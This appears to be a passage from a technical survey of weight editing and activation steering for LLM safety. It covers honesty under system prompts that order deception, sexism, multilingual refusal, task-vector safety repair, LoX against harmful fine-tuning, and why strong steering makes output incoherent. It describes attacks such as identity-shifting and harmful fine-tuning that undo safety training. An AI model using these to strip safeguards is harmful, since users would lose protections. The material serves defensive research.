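In a related experiment with 200 prompt pairs, all the weights with positive scores were in the attention output matrix or the MLP down-projection, the two matrices that write to the residual stream. Their input channels are the outputs of attention heads and MLP neurons, so the method weakens what some heads and neurons write, whereas CBSE strengthens it.

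### Honesty and sexism in five families

The main test used LIARS' BENCH, in which a system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a fact. An answer counts as honest if it agrees with the unedited model's answer to the plain question. The test compared weight editing with single-layer steering and with a system prompt instructing the model to be honest. The table gives the share of honest answers.

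| Model | Unedited | Honest prompt | Activation steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4% | 81.7% | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| Falcon3 3B | 80.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.1% | 69.1% | 53.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.7% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 94.4% |
| Reported average | 63.0% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.9% |

The last column averages 87.2%, not the reported 84.9%. The lower figure fits an OLMo score of about 61%, which the paper's appendices list for the smaller OLMo 2 1B. On that model, the honest prompt did slightly better than the edit. Another appendix lists OLMo 2 7B at 60.3% with the edit and 77.5% with the prompt, so the OLMo row is unreliable.

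Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that the edit's lead over the best alternative is significant in three of the five models and within noise in the other two. With a second judge model, the three were Llama, Phi and Falcon3. Compared with no intervention, the gain is very large in Llama and about 10 to 13 points in Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, which were already fairly honest.

The edit also works better than steering on unfamiliar wording. When the order to lie came in a single-turn format that the team had not used to build the intervention, four edited models averaged 95.8% honest answers, compared with 83.4% for steering. The edit was less reliable in conversations where the model had already given a false answer, raising Llama's honesty from 21.4% to 90.3% but lowering Falcon3's from 58.4% to 51.3%.

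For sexism, the team built separate edits from 25 questions about gender and tested them on 116 new prompts. The table gives the share of sexist answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | Activation steering | Fairness prompt | Weight edit | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 75.9% | 37.9% | 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
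| Falcon3 3B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 14.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.4% | 68.1% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.2% | 59.5% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 57.9% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 24.3% | 11.9% |

A one-sentence fairness prompt does almost as well as the edit, and the difference between them exceeds the noise only in OLMo. Using both is much more useful than using either alone. In Llama, the edit alone failed on 38 prompts and the fairness prompt alone failed on 44, with only 19 failures in common. Combined, they failed on 6.

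The benefit was smaller in the human ratings than in the judge model's. Human raters found sexist content in 38% of the edited models' answers and 53% of the original models' answers, while the judge's figures for the same answers were 26% and 55%. The raters read only 40 answers per condition, so the difference in their ratings is not statistically significant.

### The 1.15 perplexity limit and what it misses

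To limit the damage, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reject any setting that raises perplexity on Wikipedia text to at least 1.15 times the original model's. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token can therefore fall by at most 13%.

A ratio is easier to compare between model families than raw perplexity, which depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Of the six CBSE edits, those to Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 would break this limit.

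The limit also affects which method appears better. On Qwen2.5 32B, steering reached 97% honesty on a second benchmark, AI Liar, but raised perplexity to 1.62 times its original value. Within the limit, the edit reached 83.0% and steering about 58%. The comparison therefore shows which method does better for a given amount of damage, and steering may still have the higher maximum.

Edits that pass can still lower benchmark accuracy. The honesty edit lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 in Llama, where steering lowered it by 8.3. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, fell by 6.2 points on average and by 12.0 in Phi.

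Those MMLU scores come from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model generates no text. In a separate test, Llama had to write its answers to questions it had previously got right. The unedited model scored 92.4% and the edited one 60.5%, so a perplexity ratio below 1.15 does not establish that a model still works well.

Part of the effect seems to be that the models become less obedient in general. Llama's sexism edit, built without any prompts about lying, raised the model's honesty on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9% to 74.7%. It also made the model follow harmless style instructions, such as writing like a pirate, less often (95.8% to 79.2%, on only 24 prompts). None of these experiments measured refusal of harmful requests, and a model that ignores an order to lie usually answers the question rather than refusing.

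### Bringing English safety to other languages

Paired prompts can also differ in language. Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) study this problem in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They look for safety neurons, which are MLP neurons that are much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several other languages too, but the effect varied. Languages with little training data share fewer safety neurons with English, so amplification can strengthen the wrong pattern.

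Their edit instead changes the input weights of the safety neurons, so that a harmful prompt in another language produces activations closer to the English ones. Let the rows of $H$ be a layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the other language, and those of $S$ its inputs for harmless prompts. Let $D$ be the gap between the English activations and the present ones. The update $\Delta W$ minimises

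$$\lVert H\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert S\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

subject to a limit on its rank. The first term closes the gap, the second penalises changes on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the update small. Without the rank limit, the solution is

$$\Delta W = \big(H^\top H + \gamma S^\top S + \lambda I\big)^{-1} H^\top D$$

To apply the limit, the team rescales the matrix, uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to split it into rank-one parts ordered by size, and keeps the largest parts. The rescaling ensures that the largest parts are the most important to the objective.

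In a scalar example, let the harmful input be 2, the harmless input 1, the gap 3 and $\lambda = 0$. If $\gamma = 0$, then $\Delta W = 6/4 = 1.5$. This closes the gap, since $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, but also shifts the harmless output by 1.5. If $\gamma = 4$, then $\Delta W = 6/8 = 0.75$, which closes half the gap and shifts the harmless output by only 0.75.

Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts in eight languages. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit for five of those languages, and accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual maths test.

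| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew | Bengali | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 149 → 81 | 109 → 115 | 179 → 144 | 18.6% → 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 46 | 110 → 65 | 32.8% → 32.8% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 224 → 176 | 197 → 121 | 193 → 145 | 150 → 134 | 208 → 173 | 7.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 36 → 5 | 18 → 4 | 67 → 19 | 83 → 36 | 187 → 150 | 21.0% → 20.3% |
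| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60 → 17 | 30 → 5 | 56 → 14 | 118 → 81 | 182 → 152 | 27.5% → 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 64 → 4 | 81 → 15 | 100 → 41 | 157 → 112 | 31.0% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 39 → 9 | 48 → 24 | 98 → 60 | 32.0% → 31.6% |

Unsafe answers also fell in Vietnamese, Thai and Indonesian in all seven models. Bengali remained a problem in all of them, and results in Hebrew got slightly worse in both Llama models but improved in all five Qwen models. On average, the edit removed more unsafe answers than MPO, a training method for multilingual safety, in the two Llama models and fewer in the five Qwen models. Using the edit and MPO together usually worked best.

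An ablation on Llama 3.2 1B that switches two components on and off shows how easily the method can fail. The paper calls the components "UtilityAnchor" (the constraint from harmless prompts) and "Regular", which it doesn't define.

| Components | Unsafe answers | MGSM | Multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.3% | 18.6% | 26.5% |
| Both | 17.5% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| UtilityAnchor only | 68.6% | 0.1% | 24.2% |
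| Regular only | 17.3% | 11.0% | 26.0% |

With the utility constraint alone, the model lost nearly all its maths ability and gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before. If "Regular" is the penalty on the size of the update, as the name suggests, a simple explanation is that the constraint protects only what the sampled harmless prompts cover, so without the penalty the update can become very large in every other direction.

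Liang and colleagues write that "Regular" alone gives weaker safety gains, but in their table it is marginally the safest version. It lacks the protection for maths. The collapse barely shows in multilingual MMLU scores, because a score near 25% on four-option questions is already close to guessing.

### Adding and subtracting trained models

When developers train a model to be safe, they change its weights, and anyone with both versions can compute the change by subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this idea for fine-tuning in general. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the list of all weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the list after it, the task vector is

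$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

and the edited model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

A positive $\lambda$ adds what the fine-tuning taught, and a negative one removes it. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic text removed all toxic outputs but raised perplexity above $10^{10}$, making the model unusable.

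Task arithmetic works only if an edit for one task has little effect on the others. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks in image models were nearly perpendicular, which may limit interference. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that task arithmetic requires "weight disentanglement", meaning that separate directions in the weights control the model's behaviour on separate tasks.

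Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used the idea to repair safety after fine-tuning. Subtracting a base model from its chat version would give a vector that mixes safety with helpfulness. They therefore made an unsafe copy of Llama 2 7B Chat by training it on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, and subtracted that copy from the original:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

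with $\gamma = 0.5$. Their method, RESTA, adds the same vector to every model fine-tuned in the same way. The team tested it after fine-tuning on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and maths, using the CatQA questions that also appear in the ROSI experiments.

| Fine-tuning method | Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | After RESTA | Relative loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 33.6% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
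| All weights | 22.2% | 4.7% | 0.5% |

The original chat model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the questions, so RESTA recovered most of the lost safety but not all of it. The 100 training questions came from CatQA, which makes this test easier. However, the vector also helped on HarmfulQA, a set with different topics, where unsafe answers after LoRA fine-tuning fell from 18.2% to 5.9%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also randomly dropped 30% of the fine-tuning changes and enlarged the rest to compensate, which lowered the unsafe-answer rate on CatQA after LoRA fine-tuning slightly further, to 12.2%.

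*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combines a task-vector edit against harmful behaviour with activation steering. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama 2's attack success rate fell from 42.4% to 24.9% with the task-vector edit alone, and to 11.8% with the full method. If steering accounts for the further drop, a permanent weight edit alone would keep only part of the benefit.

### Extrapolating safety training

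Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) exaggerates the most important part of a model's safety training so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo it. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the change that safety training made to each weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and apply an SVD to it. If the columns of $U_m$ are the top $m$ output directions of $\Delta W$, the edited matrix is

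$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\, U_m U_m^\top \Delta W$$

As an example, let safety training change a 2 by 2 matrix by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX raises the 4 to 9 and leaves the 1 alone.

The team sets $m$ to the smallest number of directions in $\Delta W$ that, kept alone, restore the trained model's safety. This was six per matrix for one version of Llama 2 7B and three for the other models. The team safety-trained base models rather than using the developers' chat versions. The table gives attack success rates after further fine-tuning, without and with LoX.

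| Model and safety-training examples | $\alpha$ | Maths data | Alpaca | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 65,600 | 1.25 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Llama 2 7B, 22,500 | 1.25 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Mistral 7B, 65,600 | 0.5 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |
| Mistral 7B, 22,500 | 1.25 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |

Identity shifting is an attack that uses ten examples to train the model to be absolutely obedient. Its results vary a lot between runs, and the 42% in the first row is the average of 12%, 38% and 77%. LoX also protected the first Llama model against training on 100 harmful examples (63% to 9%) and on Dolly (52% to 7%). It barely helped Mistral against fine-tuning on Alpaca, and it did not help Llama against fine-tuning on maths at the highest learning rate.

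The two Mistral models differ mainly in how much safety training they received, yet one stayed coherent at $\alpha = 1.25$ and the other produced nonsense above 0.5. The safe strength therefore depends on post-training as well as architecture.

LoX makes answers worse even at a strength that Perin and colleagues consider coherent. Before any further fine-tuning, it lowered the first Llama model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5 and reduced its refusals to replies such as "No" or "No such thing." At $\alpha = 1.5$, the model answered a request about identity theft with "Your post will be checked for soreness". Extrapolating all of $\Delta W$ instead of its top directions lowered helpfulness further, to 1.53 at $\alpha = 1.25$. The paper's claim that LoX preserves usefulness is based mainly on tests after fine-tuning, which may repair some of this damage.

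### Why the two models need matching weights

Adding a task vector applies the change in each weight of one model to the weight at the same position in another. The two models therefore need matrices of the same shape, so a Llama vector cannot be added to a Qwen model of a different width, nor can a vector from an 8B Llama be added to a 1B one.

A task vector from one model may not work in a separately trained model with the same weight shapes, because weights in the same position can serve different functions. Suppose a model has two neurons, the first responding to positive inputs and the second to negative inputs, with output weights (1, 2). Fine-tuning changes these weights to (1, 5), so the task vector is (0, 3), which strengthens the response to negative inputs.

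A second model computes the same function but has its neurons in the opposite order, so its output weights are (2, 1). Adding (0, 3) gives (2, 4), which strengthens the response to positive inputs instead. Real models have thousands of neurons per layer, and nothing makes separate training runs put them in the same order.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly avoid this problem, since their neurons begin with the same roles. Ilharco and colleagues used only such models in their experiments, though they note early work on matching the neurons of separately trained models. Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer between models to future research. A safety vector from Llama 2 7B Chat is therefore a reasonable choice for repairing a fine-tune of that model, but not for repairing a Mistral model.

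Edits based on paired prompts also avoid the problem, because one can run the same prompts through any model and compute a new edit from its own activations. The best settings may still differ. In the honesty experiments, the best set of prompts and $\alpha$ varied from model to model.

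## Why strong steering makes output incoherent

A model steered too hard stops producing usable text, so choosing the right strength matters. This can happen quickly, as it did with Qwen3.5-27B. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the first 16 of the model's 64 layers and gave it 313 harmful prompts. A judge model scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50.

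| Steering strength | Answers that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 |

The vectors came from a fine-tune on insecure code and made the model more willing to give harmful answers. At strength 5, the model gave no coherent harmful answers, but only because it could hardly write. One response began with stray formatting and end-of-text markers rather than a refusal. A strength of 3 is not a general limit, because this setup adds the effects of 16 vectors in the residual stream.

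### How steering changes the next token

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model with no layers. Each context has a vector $h$, which a matrix $W$ turns into logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that the trained model reproduces the next-token probabilities in the data exactly. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, where $v$ is a difference in means, like the refusal direction.

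With a perfect fit, each logit is the log of the token's probability plus a constant. The vector $v$ therefore adds a difference of average log-probabilities to each logit, and the steered probability of token $z$ is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in contexts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability in contexts that don't. Tokens more typical of the concept have a higher $M$.

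Suppose a model can begin its answer with only three tokens: "Sure" ($M = 0$), "can't" ($M = 2$) and "sorry" ($M = 3$).

| Strength | "Sure" | "can't" | "sorry" | Both refusal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 31.2% | 21.2% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 32.8% | 60.5% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 100.0% |

The last column follows an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for concepts in general. If $\ell(\alpha)$ is the log-odds of the concept, its probability is

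$$P_\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{\ell(\alpha)}{2}\right)$$

and it rises steadily with $\alpha$. Going from strength 2 to 4 adds less than seven points of refusal.

As steering gets stronger, the choice of words also narrows. "Can't" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as the probability of "sorry" rises. Most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and only those with the highest $M$ keep rising. In this model $M$ is the same in every context, so strong steering favours the same few tokens at every position, even where the sentence needs a different word. This is a natural explanation for loops such as "sorry sorry sorry".

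The cost to prediction starts small and then accelerates. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it as the rise in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small $\alpha$, in a single context,

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

where the variance is over the tokens that the unsteered model would produce. In the example, a strength of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 0.002 and a strength of 0.2 raises it by 0.010, roughly four times as much. The team concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". In the simplified model this follows almost directly from the assumption of a perfect fit, because any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse.

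### When the added vector drowns out the prompt

Real transformers also normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer reads it and again before computing the logits. If the steering vector is added at one layer, the final logits are

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)W^\top$$

where LN is the normalisation and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that later layers do differently because of the steering. Those layers read a normalised stream, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The term $\alpha v$ has no such bound, and the logits approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$. The prompt no longer appears in this expression.

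We can reuse the refusal direction (4, 3) from the earlier example, with two prompts whose activations are (0, 10) and (10, 0). For simplicity, we ignore $R(\alpha)$ and assume normalisation scales each vector to length 1.

| Strength | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.29, 0.96) | (0.98, 0.21) |
| 100 | (0.79, 0.61) | (0.81, 0.59) |

At strength 100, the later parts of the model receive almost the same input for both prompts. Cross-entropy stops rising at this point because the output hardly changes any more.

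Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and maths. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near zero steering strength, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and then levelled off. The share of sampled answers that expressed the concept mostly followed a sigmoidal curve, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely token and the share no longer fit the curve. They did not test refusal. The general shape should be the same for refusal, since the argument applies to any difference in means, but the strength at which a model's output becomes incoherent has to be measured.

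### The off-manifold explanation

Xu and colleagues explain the loss of quality by where the activations end up. They begin by measuring two quantities on one scale. For each prompt, they take a fixed answer $A_+$ that expresses the concept and a matching answer $A_-$ that expresses its opposite, and compute

$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P(A_+)+P(A_-)}{1-P(A_+)-P(A_-)}$$

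If the two answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −2.2. The model now favours the concept more strongly but is much less likely to give either answer.

Xu and colleagues interpret this kind of utility as the ability to produce a coherent answer that fits the task. This interpretation requires an assumption, because the other 90% of the probability could be on gibberish or on good answers with different wording.

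As steering strength increased in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose almost linearly and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in either direction before levelling off.

To explain the curves, they assume that normal inputs produce activations on or near a low-dimensional surface, the activation manifold, and that later layers process activations less reliably the further they lie from it. A validity term $D$ between 0 and 1 represents this reliability. For positive strengths it is

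$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly validity decays. (The paper writes $m$ for the strength.) Negative strengths have their own three constants. The predicted curves are

$$\text{preference} = (a\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = c'\,D(\alpha) + b'$$

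Steering thus has two effects on preference, a direct push and a loss of validity, but only the loss of validity affects utility. With the invented values $\alpha_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 0.5$, $a = 1$, $c' = 5$ and the other constants at zero, the curves look like this:

| Strength | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
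| 4 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 adds almost nothing to preference and removes nearly half of the remaining utility.

These formulas fit the measurements closely. Average $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.94 to 0.99 for preference and 0.98 or 0.99 for utility, depending on the model and method. The worst single fit was 0.83. But a curve with six adjustable constants in the validity term alone can follow many smooth shapes. The fits also use only steering strength and log-odds, not a measured distance from a manifold. The equations let preference and utility have separate validity terms, although a single distance should produce only one. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the trade-off much more than the explanation for it.

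Moving activations back towards their usual region is a better test. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model to turn noise into realistic activations, using a billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model. After each steering step, they mixed the steered activation with noise and let the diffusion model clean it up.

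Correcting the steered activations with a diffusion model made text from Llama 8B models more fluent at the same level of steering effect, whether steering toward a topic or one of three personas. In one example, steering alone produced "the determination of the method for the determination of the method", while adding the correction produced a readable sentence. Diffusion models with more training helped more. This is good evidence that unusual activations cause part of the damage. Luo and colleagues often needed a steering vector at least as long as the activation itself, which also fits this explanation.

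Steering in a straight line can move activations off the manifold even when the endpoint is reasonable. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next, while straight-line steering gave outputs far from that path. Weekdays have a natural circular order, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller for refusal.

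*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steers single neurons, distinguishes two forms of broken text, repetition and scrambling. Steering late neurons, whose directions correspond to particular output tokens, typically causes repetition, while steering early neurons typically causes scrambling. The token formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues accounts well for the repetition, but scrambling is easier to explain as later layers failing on unfamiliar input.

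Repetition depends partly on which layer is steered. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), strong steering from English to Chinese led to more repetition when applied at later layers of Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Granite 4.1 8B. The exact point of failure varied, and the final layer was uniquely bad in only some cases.

### Which measures detect incoherence

Izawa and colleagues also tested whether IFEval and perplexity detect the incoherence that MMLU missed in their persona experiments. Instruction-following scores on IFEval declined modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower steering strengths. Amplifying a persona damaged coherence at lower strengths and more sharply than suppressing it. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, so it did not reflect this difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity followed coherence more closely, though not exactly.

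*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) computed perplexity by feeding the steered answers to the unsteered model. Text that is unlikely under that model scores high, but repetitive text can score low because it is easy to predict. With strong steering, Qwen2.5 switched into Chinese and reached a perplexity above 2,400, while Gemma 3 repeated words such as "contentment" and kept a low perplexity. Rejecting settings with high perplexity would have caught the Qwen failure but missed the Gemma one.

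Simple rules for detecting loops also miss some cases. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. Repeated words with separators between them passed all three rules, and also scored well on likelihood because they were predictable. In another case, the rules missed answers that had degenerated into placeholder text, but the average loss under the unsteered model rose from 0.32 to 1.41. The two checks fail on different kinds of text, so it is useful to combine them.

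A behaviour detector can score incoherent text as a success. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, a detector for refusal phrases classified such text as "not refusing". The study therefore counts a change in behaviour only if the text also passes a separate check on the variety of its word pairs. The same rule would suit tests that use a harm detector to measure stronger refusal.

Coherence is only moderately related to whether answers are correct. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that changes selected internal features to match a written request such as "be funny". The paper compared the tool with adding the request to the prompt, using 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions.

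| Model | Method | Accuracy | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 86.9% | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 |

Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 in the smaller model and 0.307 in the larger one. Answers with coherence near 1 still ended with the right letter 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those that scored 5. At a correlation of 0.30, each score explains only about 9% of the variance in the other, so neither can replace the other.

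MMLU scores fell by 13 to 20 points in the experiments of Sprejer and colleagues but hardly at all in those of Izawa and colleagues. The steering methods differ, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the larger drop is that Sprejer and colleagues made the models write out their reasoning and counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag.

### Steering only where it is needed

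Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that already have the desired property. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two targeted methods. Both use a simple classifier to set a boundary along the steering direction, and they change only the tokens below it. One method moves those tokens to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary.

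Suppose the boundary is 9.3 and the target is 11.8. The table shows where three tokens end up.

| Original position | Uniform steering by 5 | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 8.8 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 12.0 | 17.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Only uniform steering pushes the last token far beyond the usual range. Reflection makes the smallest change to the second token, which was already close to the boundary.

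The team gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts with instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. Each cell lists the judge's score for the trait, then for coherence, both out of 100.

| Model and trait | Good prompt | Bad prompt | Uniform | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 / 95 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
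| Llama, compassion | 81 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 / 95 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 / 95 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

These single answers show no general advantage for targeted steering. Targeted steering kept more coherence for compassion in Llama, but it did no better than uniform steering for honesty. Uniform steering also made Qwen the most honest. The coherence scores are similar partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence obtained with the good prompt.

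The advantage is clearer outside those chosen settings. Uniform steering worked only in a narrow range of layers and strengths, and coherence fell sharply beyond it. Some damage also appeared only in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering in Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering. It stayed stable with reflection, and moving tokens to a target gave a result between the two.

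Reflection also did better on knowledge tests. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering, and reflection lowered this to 78.9% for honesty and 82.1% for compassion. Uniform steering lowered it by about 13 and 7 points, respectively. Herbster and colleagues conclude that uniform steering damages abilities most, but for honesty the move-to-target method lost more on this test, about 16 points. Many neutral tokens in Llama fell below the honesty boundary, so move-to-target steered them as well.

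Izawa and colleagues steered only three attention heads in each model, all in a single layer, which they had found to strongly influence persona. To compare steering locations, they calculated the average persona score attainable while coherence stayed at 80 or more. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5 7B, this score was 60.7 when they steered the three heads and 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions were attempts to amplify safety-related traits such as "evil" in Llama, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better.

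Steering can also rotate activations without changing their length. In Gemma 2 2B, *Selective Steering* had a repetition score of 0.02, compared with 0.82 for an earlier rotation method.

The direction of steering can matter as much as the method. In the multi-turn conversations of *Model vs. User* (2026), steering Qwen with a uniform vector towards one of two opposing values raised its repetition score from 0.09 to about 0.7. Steering towards the other value left the score at its usual level. Testing a vector in one direction therefore gives little assurance about its effect in the other.

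### What carries over to weight edits

Nearly all of this evidence comes from activation steering. The main exception comes from Xu and colleagues, who also scaled trained weight updates up and down, using both LoRA and direct changes to one layer's down-projection. The preference and utility curves had the same general shape as with steering vectors, and the validity formula fitted the utility curves equally well. The trade-off therefore extends to at least some weight changes. However, those updates were trained on traits and writing concepts, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored.

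The limiting argument applies only partly to rank-one weight edits. For an input $x$, the edit $\alpha v k^\top$ adds $\alpha(k^\top x)v$ to a layer's output. If the model adds this output to the residual stream without rescaling it, a very large $\alpha$ makes $v$ or $-v$ dominate the stream, depending on the sign of $k^\top x$. The prompt can then affect the result only through that sign, which in ROSI has no built-in connection to harm.

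CBSE multiplies the output of selected heads, which has a different limit because that output still depends on the prompt. Such edits can also harm the model's predictions, and perplexity was higher after CBSE. LoX, which extrapolates safety training, produced nonsense at high strengths. Several kinds of weight edits therefore risk incoherence, even where the exact theory does not apply.

Kunda and colleagues derived error bounds for converting weight updates into vectors, and these bounds grow with the size of the update. A strength that is safe for a steering vector is therefore not necessarily safe for a weight edit.

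Only some of the remedies can be built into a model's weights. Steer2Edit, for example, largely restricts its edits to a few heads. The boundary in targeted steering is harder to build in, because it is an if-then rule that no single weight matrix can express. A layer with a bias could store reflection without the rule, since that is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. But this would weaken the trait where it was already strong, moving the token at 12.0 in the example down to 6.6.

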